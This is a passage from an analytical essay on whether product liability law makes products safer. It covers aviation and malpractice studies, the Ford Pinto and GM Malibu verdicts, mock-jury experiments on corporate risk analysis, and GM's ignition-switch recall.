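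Two tests support the view that the law was responsible. Planes that turned 18 in the years after 1994 also had about 12 percent fewer accidents once they lost their liability cover, and a made-up law dated 1987 had no effect in the same calculation. The evidence is weakest on the severity of accidents. When Helland and Tabarrok separated minor accidents from serious ones, only the minor ones fell, by an amount they themselves consider too large to believe. Yet their estimate that the law would prevent 58 deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell in proportion to all the others.

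Holding the design of each plane fixed is the study's main strength, but it means the study measures only how customers respond to the end of liability, not how manufacturers do. If the threat of lawsuits had made Cessna and Piper build safer planes in the 1970s, those planes would still have had their better designs in 2000, and the benefit would not appear in the results. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against applying their results to other products, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of information about safety. Someone who takes a medicine has much less control than a pilot over whether the product causes harm.

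Liability may also have kept older planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and they blame these costs for a 90 percent fall in sales of new small aircraft. With few new planes to buy, people kept flying old ones. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Liability explains that whole increase only if it caused nearly all of the fall in sales, but it is plausible that lawsuits can make new models safer while also raising their prices and so keeping people in older ones.

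### Hospitals

Medicine has the most research, because many American states have capped damages for malpractice. Van Rooij and Brownlee cover a review that includes eight studies of how patients fared after states capped awards for pain and suffering. Six of the eight found no change in measures such as deaths, avoidable hospital stays and surgical complications.

Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) is one of the two studies that found a change. Using American birth records, they found that caps on damages for pain and suffering increased complications during labour, while limits on joint and several liability reduced them. Van Rooij and Brownlee mistakenly report the first result as a 6 percent decrease. Both results fit the theory that doctors take more care when their own mistakes cost them more, since a cap lowers what a careless doctor can expect to pay and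 the other reform can raise it.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found a larger effect in hospitals. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped damages between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not introduce caps in that period. Reported preventable injuries, such as certain complications after surgery, rose by 10 to 15 percent, according to the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom's review of their draft for Jotwell. The final paper also found more preventable injuries after the caps, according to *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality.

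Engstrom found it somewhat surprising that patients became less safe, because negligent doctors pay so little of the cost of their mistakes. Insurance covers most claims, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on her record. Injuries increased gradually, which may explain why studies of the first years after a cap found no increase. Zabinski and Black found no increase in deaths, and suggest that most of the additional mistakes were not serious enough to kill.

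Another explanation is that the caps changed what hospitals recorded. Zabinski and Black identified injuries from billing records, and a hospital that worries less about lawsuits might record its mistakes more openly. Injuries would then appear to rise even if care stayed the same, while deaths, which are harder to leave out, would not. But hospitals also code complications to get paid, so they have less reason to hide them. The figures can't separate worse care from better records, and better records would suggest that the threat of lawsuits had made hospitals more secretive.

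The most recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), is less favourable to the idea that malpractice suits protect patients. It assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce claims and medical spending without generally making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, funded the work. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that most of the studies predate the discovery of a flaw in a common method. When states change their laws in different years, the method compares states that changed late with states that changed early. If the harm from a cap builds up slowly, as Zabinski and Black found, the early states are still getting worse during the comparison, so the later caps look less harmful than they are.

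Courtemanche and Garuccio's review also describes evidence on whether liability encourages people to look for problems. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied active-duty soldiers treated on military bases, who cannot sue for malpractice, and found that their doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures. Studies of damage caps and testing have given mixed results, but the military case is the most extreme because it removes the threat of a lawsuit entirely. A negligence rule makes testing worthwhile when people can be blamed for skipping a test. A doctor who skips a scan can be blamed because other doctors can tell the court that they would have ordered one. A company is harder to blame for skipping a test that nobody outside it has thought of.

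### Is the case for product liability easy or uneasy?

The lack of clear evidence led to an argument in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2010 about whether product liability is worth having. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* points out that lawsuits are only one reason for companies to make safe products. A company that injures its customers also loses sales, and regulators impose safety standards. Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to add little to those pressures for widely sold products, which journalists and regulators watch closely. But the cost is large, because getting a dollar to an injured person takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

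Their statistical evidence came from small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. None of the studies they found showed that more litigation had reduced accidents, although litigation grew enormously in the 1970s and 1980s. In Robert Martin's aircraft study, for example, the accident rate fell faster between 1950 and 1969 than between 1970 and 1989, when manufacturers faced far more lawsuits. But safety may have improved more slowly in the later period because manufacturers had already made the easiest changes.

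The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products whose makers can do little to improve safety. Polinsky and Shavell replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that manufacturers can strengthen an aircraft's structure, add backup systems or use an inactivated virus in a vaccine. But they had already accepted that market pressure and regulation may be stronger for these three products than for most, so liability might improve safety more for other products.

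Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that lawsuits alert consumers and regulators to dangers. Polinsky and Shavell agreed that this can happen, but said accident rates should then have fallen as litigation grew. They added that Goldberg and Zipursky had cited no study in which product liability reduced accidents.

The most important objection, made by Goldberg and Zipursky, is that the studies measured the move from negligence to a stricter form of liability, not the difference between having liability and having none. Negligence law might already have prevented many accidents. Polinsky and Shavell called this implausible, because if liability for negligence had reduced accidents, a stricter rule should have prompted more precautions and reduced them further.

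That reply works only if companies had useful precautions left to take. In Shavell's example of an accident that would cost 100, negligence and strict liability both lead a company to choose moderate care, which cuts the expected loss from 15 to 10. Switching from one rule to the other would not change the company's care, but abolishing both would raise the expected loss by half. Polinsky and Shavell are thinking of precautions that a court applying negligence would overlook, such as how fast a factory cools its soft drink bottles. Their reply is strong for a product with many such precautions. But if a product's important precautions are obvious, the studies could find no effect of stricter liability even if liability as a whole saved many lives.

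Goldberg and Zipursky have good reason to doubt that the studies measure the whole benefit of liability, but they offer no estimate of their own. Polinsky and Shavell are right that nobody had shown that liability reduced product accidents, and that legal costs alone are a reason to ask for that evidence. Their case for limiting liability is strongest for products that regulators already watch closely and whose dangers customers can see.

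### What a finding of no effect can hide

Polinsky and Shavell write that product liability has no "measurable effect" on the frequency of accidents, which doesn't rule out an effect too small to detect. Viscusi similarly admits, in discussing punitive damages, that no statistical test can prove an effect is exactly zero. The less precise a study is, the larger the effect it could have missed.

By a rough calculation from Viscusi's figures, states with punitive damages had 4.1 more accidental deaths per 100,000 people than states without them, but the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.3 fewer to 11.4 more. If it were 3.3 fewer, punitive damages would have been preventing about 8,000 deaths a year. That is implausible, especially as most accidental deaths have nothing to do with a company's misconduct. But an effect a tenth as large would still matter, and the comparison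 could not have detected it. Viscusi's adjusted results account for more factors but still depend on only four states without punitive damages.

An overall effect near zero can also result from two large effects that offset each other. Liability might lead a manufacturer to build safer aircraft but also make them so expensive that pilots keep flying their old ones, leaving the accident rate unchanged. Separating the two effects would require records of what manufacturers changed and why, which accident statistics do not contain.

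## Do juries punish companies that put risks in writing?

The best-known warning against putting risks in writing comes from a crash on a California freeway in May 1972. Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled in the middle lane, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. Metal parts near the rear axle punctured the fuel tank as the impact pushed it forward, and the car caught fire. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In 1978 a jury ordered Ford to pay Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages.

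Ford wrote a memo that weighed deaths against costs, but it was about a different danger from the one in the Pinto case, and the jury never saw it. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel tank, and the jury punished the company after reading the calculation. Even specialists repeat this. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, describes the calculation as a study of whether to move the Pinto's tank, and imagines the jury comparing a death with the $11.

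### What the Pinto jury saw

The Ford memo dealt with a federal test for fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over, not with rear-end crashes. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977) reproduces its main table. Ford's analysts expected that meeting the test would prevent 180 deaths (valued at $200,000 each), 180 serious burns ($67,000 each) and 2,100 vehicle fires ($700 each). They put the total benefit at $49.5 million and the cost at about $137 million, or $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks.

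The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo covered American cars in general, not Pintos specifically, according to a summary of his article in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*. The $200,000 was the federal regulator's figure, according to Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford Pinto’*. Overlawyered is a blog that campaigns against excessive litigation, but the memo's title and vehicle count fit the first correction.

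The trial judge kept the memo out of evidence, according to the California Court of Appeal's ruling on Ford's appeal, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The jurors instead saw documents that bore more directly on the Pinto. Ford's own crash tests at about 21 miles per hour had punctured the fuel tank, and the results had reached the executives who approved the car. The jurors also saw an April 1971 report that recommended waiting until 1976 to protect the tanks of several Ford models with a rubber shield or an inner bladder, at $4 to $8 per car. The court's discussion puts the expected saving from waiting at $20.9 million, but the passage it quotes from the report gives $10.9 million.

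The most damaging witness was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests. He testified that senior managers knew the tank could rupture at low speed and went ahead to save money. He also told the jury that Ford weighed lives against savings and profits, so they heard about the practice without seeing the famous memo.

The trial judge cut the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million, partly because the jury's figure was 44 times Grimshaw's compensation. The California Court of Appeal upheld the lower amount. Ford earned $983 million after tax in 1976, so $3.5 million was little more than a day's profit. It was also less than a third of the $10.9 million that Ford's engineers had expected to save by waiting, though other victims could also sue.

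The case gives companies some reason to fear written analysis. The appeal judges found malice partly because Ford had put off repairs after a "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". But the crash tests and Copp's testimony would have shown that Ford knew about the danger even if nobody had written down the savings. If Ford had also skipped the tests to avoid creating evidence, a plaintiff could have accused it of selling a car without checking the tank.

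The law also required the kind of comparison that the judges condemned. Two weeks before the case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that once a plaintiff showed that a product's design had caused the injury, the manufacturer could have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. A company would struggle to prove this without having studied the question.

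### How dangerous the Pinto was

Schwartz also compared the Pinto with other vehicles, and the notes to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on business ethics, give his main figures. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars and 6.8 per million for all vehicles. The Pinto's death rate from all accidents was 8.7 percent below the average for the smallest class of car in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976.

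These figures don't show that the Pinto's fuel tank was safe. In another comparison, for 1975 to 1980, the rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire was about 22 percent higher for the Pinto than for other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading too much into this. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, while later Pintos had safer tanks. The Pinto was therefore about as safe as other small cars overall, but probably more dangerous when hit from behind. Grimshaw's case was about that danger and Ford's decision not to pay for a cheap remedy.

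Ford tried to show the jury accident data from Washington State, to prove that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to burn their occupants. The judge excluded the data because they included few Pinto fires, relied on field reports of doubtful quality, and mixed early Pintos with later ones that Ford had modified. Better accident records might have helped Ford's defence.

### The Malibu verdict

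In a June 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey did a "value analysis" of deaths in fuel-fed fires and put the value of a life at $200,000. According to Viscusi, Ivey concluded that moving the fuel tank would cost more than it was worth, and General Motors left the tank where it was.

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.8 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people who were severely burned when another driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. General Motors' analysis was central to the case, and jurors told reporters that the company valued life too lightly. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one said. The court later reduced the punitive damages to about $1 billion. In another fuel-tank case, *Moseley v. General Motors*, jurors who awarded $101 million in punitive damages said the company must have known about the danger because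 its officials had analysed it.

By 2015 Viscusi had identified more than 100 punitive awards of over $100 million. Ten were in cases about cars, and he blames the company's own risk analysis for most of those ten. But the list includes only very large awards, so it can't show how often a jury saw a risk analysis and sided with the company or awarded less. Testing whether written analysis makes a large award more likely would require a sample that includes those trials too.

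Accounts of why juries reached these verdicts can also be unreliable. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Viscusi wrote in 2015 that jurors had accused Chrysler's officials of having "cold-bloodedly calculated" that it would be cheaper to fight lawsuits than to fix the door latch. His earlier *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) had attributed the same words to the lawyers suing Chrysler. Lawyers have good reason to present a company's calculation as its main wrongdoing, but the jurors may have been angrier about the latch.

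Courts also cut many of the largest awards. A California court withdrew its approval of a $290 million punitive award against Ford after the US Supreme Court tightened the limits on such awards in 2003, FindLaw reports. Companies that judge the danger of putting risks in writing by the juries' original awards will overestimate it.

### Testing the effect on mock jurors

Viscusi designed an experiment to isolate the effect of a risk analysis. He asked 489 adults eligible for jury service to read about a car accident and decide what the company should pay. In every version the company had chosen not to spend more on safety, but the versions differed in whether it had first done a risk analysis, and what kind.

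Viscusi found that mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages against a company that had analyzed the costs and benefits of a repair. A sound analysis of the kind that government agencies use did not protect the company. If the analysis showed that the repair would cost more than it was worth, a court using Learned Hand's formula should not even find the company negligent.

Ford and General Motors had valued a life at $200,000 because courts awarded roughly that much for a death. Government agencies use a much higher figure, the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and would pay $900 to remove it, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Viscusi tested whether jurors would be more lenient toward a company that used a higher figure, and found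 that higher figures led to larger awards. He thinks jurors want to "send the company a message", so they start from the company's number and go above it. In his illustration, a company that values a life at $1 million might have to pay $2 million, while one that uses $7 million might have to pay $10 million.

A company does not necessarily lose money by valuing life more highly. In the experiment the company always decides against the repair, but in practice a company that values a life at $7 million will make repairs that a company using $1 million would reject, so it should face fewer suits. With the amounts in Viscusi's illustration, each award against it is five times as large, so it would pay less in punitive damages only if its extra repairs prevented more than four fifths of the suits. That is possible when most of the available repairs are cheap, but it is hard to achieve.

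Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reported two more experiments. In the first, mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial. In the second, he gave jurors model instructions for setting awards that would deter companies by the right amount, and they could not or would not follow them. Defence lawyers may therefore be able to reduce awards through how they present a company's analysis, but the second experiment suggests that a judge's explanation of the law won't reduce them.

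### Bias or a difference of values?

Viscusi blames hindsight. When a jury hears a case, somebody has already died, and the jury compares that death with the few dollars a safer part would have cost. The company had to compare the cost of putting the part in every car with a small chance of an accident in each.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published comment on Viscusi's experiment, MacCoun accepted the results but not hindsight bias as the explanation. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that it had been more likely than it seemed beforehand. Detecting it requires comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't, but everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident. Viscusi also had no evidence that participants who read a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggested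 that jurors may reject the idea of trading lives for money, in which case teaching them about probability would not change their verdicts.

Reid Hastie and Viscusi did make the right comparison in a 1998 study. They asked people whether it was reckless for a railway to keep running trains over track that safety inspectors had found dangerous. Only some of them knew that an accident had followed. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that jurors were more prone to hindsight bias than judges, and recommended that judges set punitive damages.

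Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that the study could not support this. Its participants had not deliberated, and Exxon had helped to pay for the research, as it had for Viscusi's comparison of states. He also noted that an accident is evidence about risk. People could estimate the danger of launching a space shuttle in cold weather far better after *Challenger* exploded than before. Similarly, if a company reports a one-in-a-million chance of a door failing and the door then fails, jurors have good reason to doubt the estimate. But companies take thousands of small risks, so some that they estimated accurately will still come true, and juries hear only about the risks that come true.

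Another experiment by Viscusi shows that jurors judge safety decisions very differently from economists. An airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected loss was always $1,500, but the scenarios ranged from a 1 in 10 chance of $15,000 in property damage to a one in a million chance of a $1.5 billion crash that killed 290 people. By Learned Hand's formula the airline was not negligent, because the repair cost more than the expected loss. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson 2003), a review of a book that includes the experiment, reports that 84 percent of participants still awarded punitive damages. The share was 74 to 78 percent when only property was at stake and 95 to 96 percent when people died.

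Feigenson doubts that all these people were wrong. They may have thought that a company should make any affordable repair unless the cost is far greater than the danger, and $2,000 is not far above $1,500. About 30 percent of the judges who read the same stories also chose punitive damages, rising to 69 percent when 290 people died, which makes it harder to dismiss the jurors' answers as confusion. A company has to plan for such verdicts either way, but how it can respond depends on the explanation. Better charts might help if jurors misjudge probabilities, but if they think it is wrong to leave a $2,000 fault alone when lives are at stake, the company's safest course is to fix it.

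### Mock jurors and real juries

Real juries award punitive damages much less often than these experiments suggest. Feigenson cites a study of trials in 74 counties from 1988 to 1990, in which juries awarded them in 8.6 percent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. The experiments could still be right, because most real trials contain no evidence that the company knowingly left a danger in place, while every participant in the airline experiment read such evidence. But a company can't estimate its own chance of punishment from the 84 percent.

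The largest set of experiments is in Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues' book *Punitive Damages* (2002), which Feigenson was reviewing. The research used more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 people, and ExxonMobil partly funded it. Deliberation raised awards. Lempert was therefore right that individual answers are a poor guide to what juries do, but the awards in Viscusi's experiments may have been too low because participants did not deliberate. MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, but that evidence concerns how people judge risk, not how much money they award.

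Researchers also disagree about whether judges would treat companies differently from juries. Theodore Eisenberg and his colleagues found no significant difference between the two on punitive damages, but Hersch and Viscusi (2002) contest that finding in *Punitive Damages*.

There is little evidence that careful analysis has helped defendants. In Viscusi's first experiment, a sound analysis brought no leniency, and his list of huge verdicts excludes, by definition, any case that a company won. The best evidence that analysis could help is indirect. In his follow-up, the way an analysis was presented affected the awards, and MacCoun mentions research in which defence lawyers' closing arguments reduced hindsight bias. An analysis can also help a company by leading to a repair that prevents an accident, but the experiments covered only analyses that companies used as a reason to do nothing.

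### How companies might respond

Schwartz believed that many companies hesitate to weigh safety against cost because they know that juries find it unconscionable. Viscusi suggests that the verdicts against car makers also explain why General Motors later restricted what its employees could write about safety. His experiments can't test this, because the participants were playing jurors, not managers. A manager who expects a jury to punish a written analysis might stop doing the analysis, ask lawyers to commission it so that legal privilege protects it, or approve the repair to avoid having to defend refusing it. Stopping the analysis makes customers less safe, while approving the repair makes them safer.

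Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks as government agencies do, using the value of a statistical life. If the repair cost more than it was worth, the company would not be negligent, and plaintiffs could not show the analysis to the jury. If the repair was worth the cost and the company skipped it, the analysis would have no protection. This would remove the penalty that the experiments found for careful work. But the protection would depend on the company's own estimate of how many people the danger would hurt, so a company that set the estimate too low could skip the repair and still keep the analysis from the jury.

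## What did lawsuits do to car makers' designs and files?

American car makers have faced far more product liability suits than their foreign rivals. In 1992 Ford had more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States, while Ford of Europe had one, according to Castaing. The car industry is therefore a good place to look for evidence that the threat of lawsuits leads companies to build safer products or to write less down. But Congress introduced federal safety standards for cars as the suits began to multiply, and companies with a reputation for dangerous cars also lose customers. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the effects of these pressures.

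### Road deaths and five redesigns

John Graham of Harvard made the most thorough attempt to test whether road deaths fell as litigation grew, in *The Liability Maze* (1991), edited by Peter Huber and Robert Litan. He applied regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to American road deaths from 1950 to 1988. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that he found essentially no effect from litigation. More litigation went with slightly more deaths, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. He did find that federal regulation was a main reason for the fall in deaths.

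Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object to Graham's measure of litigation, a count of reported "crashworthiness" cases, in which the plaintiff says that a car's design made her injuries worse, whoever caused the crash. They could not tell which cases the count included, and they suspect that crashworthiness suits grew faster than other suits over cars. Graham's study also covered deaths but not injuries. Graham himself warned readers not to make too much of the result.

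Timing is another difficulty. Garber (1998) points out that a car maker won't know for decades what a design will cost it in lawsuits. Designers therefore respond to the suits they expect, not to the number that courts report that year. Cars also stay on the road for many years, so a design that Ford improved in 1975 because it feared lawsuits would still have been saving people in 1985, when the number of cases was quite different.

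The effect Graham was looking for may also have been too small to detect. In the same book, Murray Mackay of the University of Birmingham estimated that liability added several hundred dollars to the cost of the average car, according to FEE's *Book Review* (1992), written by a fellow of the free-market Cato Institute. If the figure was $300 and Americans bought 14 million vehicles a year, liability cost buyers $4.2 billion a year. Valuing each life at $9 million, lawsuits would have had to prevent about 470 deaths a year to justify that cost, assuming they had no other benefit. That is roughly 1 percent of the 45,000 or so people who died on American roads each year. At $3 million a life, which is closer to what the government used at the time, it is about 3 percent. Annual road deaths change by that much for many other reasons.

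Graham also studied five safety problems in detail: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions that slipped out of "Park", the roll bar of the Jeep CJ, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. For each he asked whether liability had been a necessary, sufficient, contributing or insignificant cause of the improvements that followed. He never found it necessary. Manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to concern for their reputations, and he thought those pressures would have produced each change eventually. But he judged that liability had contributed in most cases, sometimes by speeding up the change.

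Polinsky and Shavell emphasise Graham's finding that lawsuits were not necessary for safety improvements, while Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise that lawsuits made the improvements happen sooner. The earlier timing deserves more weight than Polinsky and Shavell give it, because people die during a delay. If a redesign saves 20 people a year and lawsuits bring it forward by two years, the lawsuits have saved 40 people, although by Graham's test they were not necessary.

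Graham's cases also support Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that lawsuits alert consumers to dangers. He wrote that bad publicity about a product and its maker was often lawsuits' most important contribution to safety, so some of the pressure he credited to customers had begun with a trial. The Pinto shows how hard it is to separate the effect of lawsuits from other pressures. Polinsky and Shavell infer that something other than liability led Ford to modify older Pintos, because it did so voluntarily even though a jury might have taken this as an admission. But Ford announced that recall in June 1978, four months after the $125 million verdict and during a federal investigation.

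Schwartz noticed another limit of Graham's five cases. They concern models already on the road when people began to complain. Graham did not look for evidence on the design of new models, where fear of lawsuits might have most of its effect, or none.

### Cars from countries without the lawsuits

A comparison with Europe and Japan avoids some of these problems, because companies there made similar cars for similar customers and seldom faced product suits. In *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, Charles Babcock (1994), a lawyer at General Motors (GM), reasons that if companies needed American-style liability to compete on safety, European cars would be strikingly less safe than American cars of the same size. He thinks they clearly were not. At the 1993 Geneva and Frankfurt motor shows, manufacturers were promoting side airbags, seat belt tensioners and stronger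 bodies.

Babcock gives no injury figures, and some of his evidence weakens the comparison. A Saab official told him that Saab tried to make its cars equally safe wherever it sold them. If so, Swedish buyers also got any protection Saab added for fear of American juries. The same problem arose with space heaters, across states instead of countries. European governments also regulate cars, so the comparison can show at most that regulation and customers were enough to produce safe cars, not that lawsuits added nothing.

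The same comparison is a problem for Castaing's argument that fear of lawsuits makes American engineers avoid radical designs and delay improvements. Babcock dislikes the liability system as much as Castaing does, but he admits that engineers who condemn it struggle to name a feature American cars lack because of it. One researcher thought fear of liability had delayed antilock brakes. Babcock writes that if it did, the fear was misplaced, because no surge in claims followed when the brakes became common.

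### What manufacturers told interviewers

For *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter of the research organisation RAND interviewed product safety officials at large manufacturers and drew on legal and academic writing. They separated the influence of lawsuits from that of regulation and demand by asking officials about all three. They concluded that product liability was the most fundamental outside pressure on design, ahead of the market and the threat of regulation.

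Schwartz found that the interviews imperfectly support the summary. Eads and Reuter had covered nine manufacturers. In their detailed account, they stress regulation and reputation, and suggest that liability had significantly improved the safety of designs at only one of the nine. People who run product safety departments may also overrate the effect of lawsuits, since the threat of a suit helps them argue for their budgets. Similarly, the risk manager of a supermarket chain told Schwartz that managers there often turned down safety proposals that promised only goodwill, but usually approved one if he could show that it would have prevented a recent payout.

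In the Conference Board's survey, 35 percent of companies had made products safer because of liability they had already experienced, but only 19 percent had done so because of liability they expected. The economic theory of deterrence depends on the second group, since a company is supposed to add the safety feature before anyone gets hurt.

One reason for the gap may be that designers can learn little from verdicts. Goldberg and Zipursky cite Eads and Reuter as evidence that lawsuits influence design, but add that the signals often give no clear direction. Babcock gives a hypothetical example. One plaintiff argues that a car's fuel tank should have been on the left side, another that it should have been on the right, and another that either side would do. Three juries agree with them, and then three more reject the same arguments about the same model. No jury gives reasons, and the verdicts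 arrive years after the engineers finished their work. With a federal standard, engineers know in advance what the car must do. Babcock therefore believes lawsuits affect car design far less than regulation does.

He was more confident about what lawsuits mean for paperwork. He wrote that many design cases rest on engineers' gloomy predictions, which turn out to be wrong once the car is on sale. He suggested that convincing engineers that accurate reports matter might be the best way to reduce legal risk, and fourteen years later his company was teaching its staff which words to avoid.

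### The ignition switch

Those lessons became notorious because of an ignition switch that GM bought from the supplier Delphi for the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags could not inflate. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required.

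GM did not recall the cars until 2014. It then hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block and former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes engineers who knew about the stalls early on but considered them an inconvenience, because a driver could still steer to the side of the road. They did not realize that the airbags would not work when the car lost power.

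In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice headed "Engine Stalls", which said that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident and should remove unnecessary items from their key rings. GM sent nothing to owners. In March engineers presented an internal committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch, and GM soon closed the matter without a fix. In December it sent dealers a formal service bulletin on the same fault, but left out the word "stall". The employee who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word, because it could raise a safety concern and suggest that GM should recall the cars. A mechanic who searched the bulletins for "stall" could have missed this one.

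In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged. Cars with the new switch did not have the problem, but GM's investigators could not work out why later models were safer because the parts records showed no difference.

GM's lawyers began to see claims from these crashes in the same year and treated them as cases to value and settle. Committees of lawyers, with support from engineers, met to decide what each case was worth. Only some of the lawyers thought they should also watch for patterns that pointed to a safety problem. When a junior lawyer raised the possibility of a recall, colleagues answered that the engineers were already working on it.

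In a 2008 training presentation on how to write about safety, GM told staff to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design", "safety" with "has potential safety implications", and "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter". It also listed phrases to avoid, including "death trap" and "rolling sarcophagus". Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want notes. Valukas found no written policy against taking them.

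The GM case is the best evidence from the car industry that fear of legal discovery changed what people wrote. It is weaker evidence that this fear delayed the recall, because by 2008 GM's engineers had already misjudged the stalls, closed the matter and changed the part. The missing notes did harm later, when nobody could establish who had agreed to do what. GM may also have had different reasons for different omissions. A company avoids notes because a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain them, but the drafter of the bulletin was thinking of a recall, which the federal regulator handles. No evidence shows that lawsuits explain the unchanged part number, although it did more than any choice of words to mislead GM's own investigators.

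### How a lawsuit exposed the changed part

Brooke Melton died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents sued GM, and an engineer working for their lawyer, Lance Cooper, compared the switch from her car with a newer one. The two had the same part number, but the newer switch had a longer plunger and took more force to turn. In April 2013 Cooper showed both parts to DeGiorgio, who testified under oath that he had not approved a change. Delphi later produced the form he had signed approving it.

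Discovery in one lawsuit had thus uncovered what GM's investigators had missed for years, but GM was still slow to recall the cars. It settled with the Meltons for $5 million in September 2013. A committee met in December and wanted more analysis, and GM decided to recall the first cars only at the end of January 2014. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million. GM at first linked the switch to at least 12 deaths, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

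In May 2014 GM paid a $35 million civil penalty for failing to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, about the defect on time. In September 2015 it agreed to pay the federal government $900 million and accept an independent monitor for three years. In return, prosecutors put off criminal charges, which they later dropped. GM admitted that it had misled the regulator and customers. Prosecutors said the concealment began in the spring of 2012, when some employees already knew that the switch could disable the airbags. They charged no individuals.

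GM also lost a legal defence by staying silent about the switch. Its 2009 bankruptcy should have shielded the reorganised company from many older claims, but in 2016 a federal appeals court allowed claims over the switch to go ahead, because GM had never told owners about the defect and they had had no chance to object.

### Two objections to Valukas

In a letter to Valukas, the consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his investigation of GM a corporate defence against criminal charges. It rejected the idea that GM honestly did not regard stalling as a safety problem. GM had lost a court case on that question in the 1970s. In May 2004 a committee of senior managers approved a safety recall of Oldsmobile Bravada and GMC Envoy vehicles because an electrical fault could make them stall. The regulator had earlier surveyed 76 owners, and all of them called stalling a hazard. Other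 manufacturers had carried out about 300 recalls for stalling.

This is hard to reconcile with a company-wide belief that stalls were harmless. It reflects less badly on individual engineers, who may not have known about the other recall. The faults also differed, since the electrical fault could leave a Bravada unable to restart, while a Cobalt driver could turn the key back. But the managers who approved the 2004 recall had good reason to ask about other cars that stalled, and Valukas did not mention that recall.

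Evan Slavitt, the general counsel of another company, made the opposite objection in *A Failure to Start*, an ACC Docket article for in-house lawyers. Valukas had faulted GM's lawyers for failing to spot a pattern in the claims, and Slavitt replied that Valukas never showed they could have. A company like GM receives claims about every part of its cars, and claims about some parts will rise for years by chance. He added that claims can also rise because plaintiffs' lawyers hear about a successful case and look for others like it.

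Slavitt illustrates this with invented figures, in which yearly claims about the ignition run 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12 while claims about several other parts also creep up. By a rough calculation, if the true rate were constant, a rise that steady would happen by chance about once in 200 tries. But a car has hundreds of parts, so a company that tracked them all should expect one or two such rises by chance.

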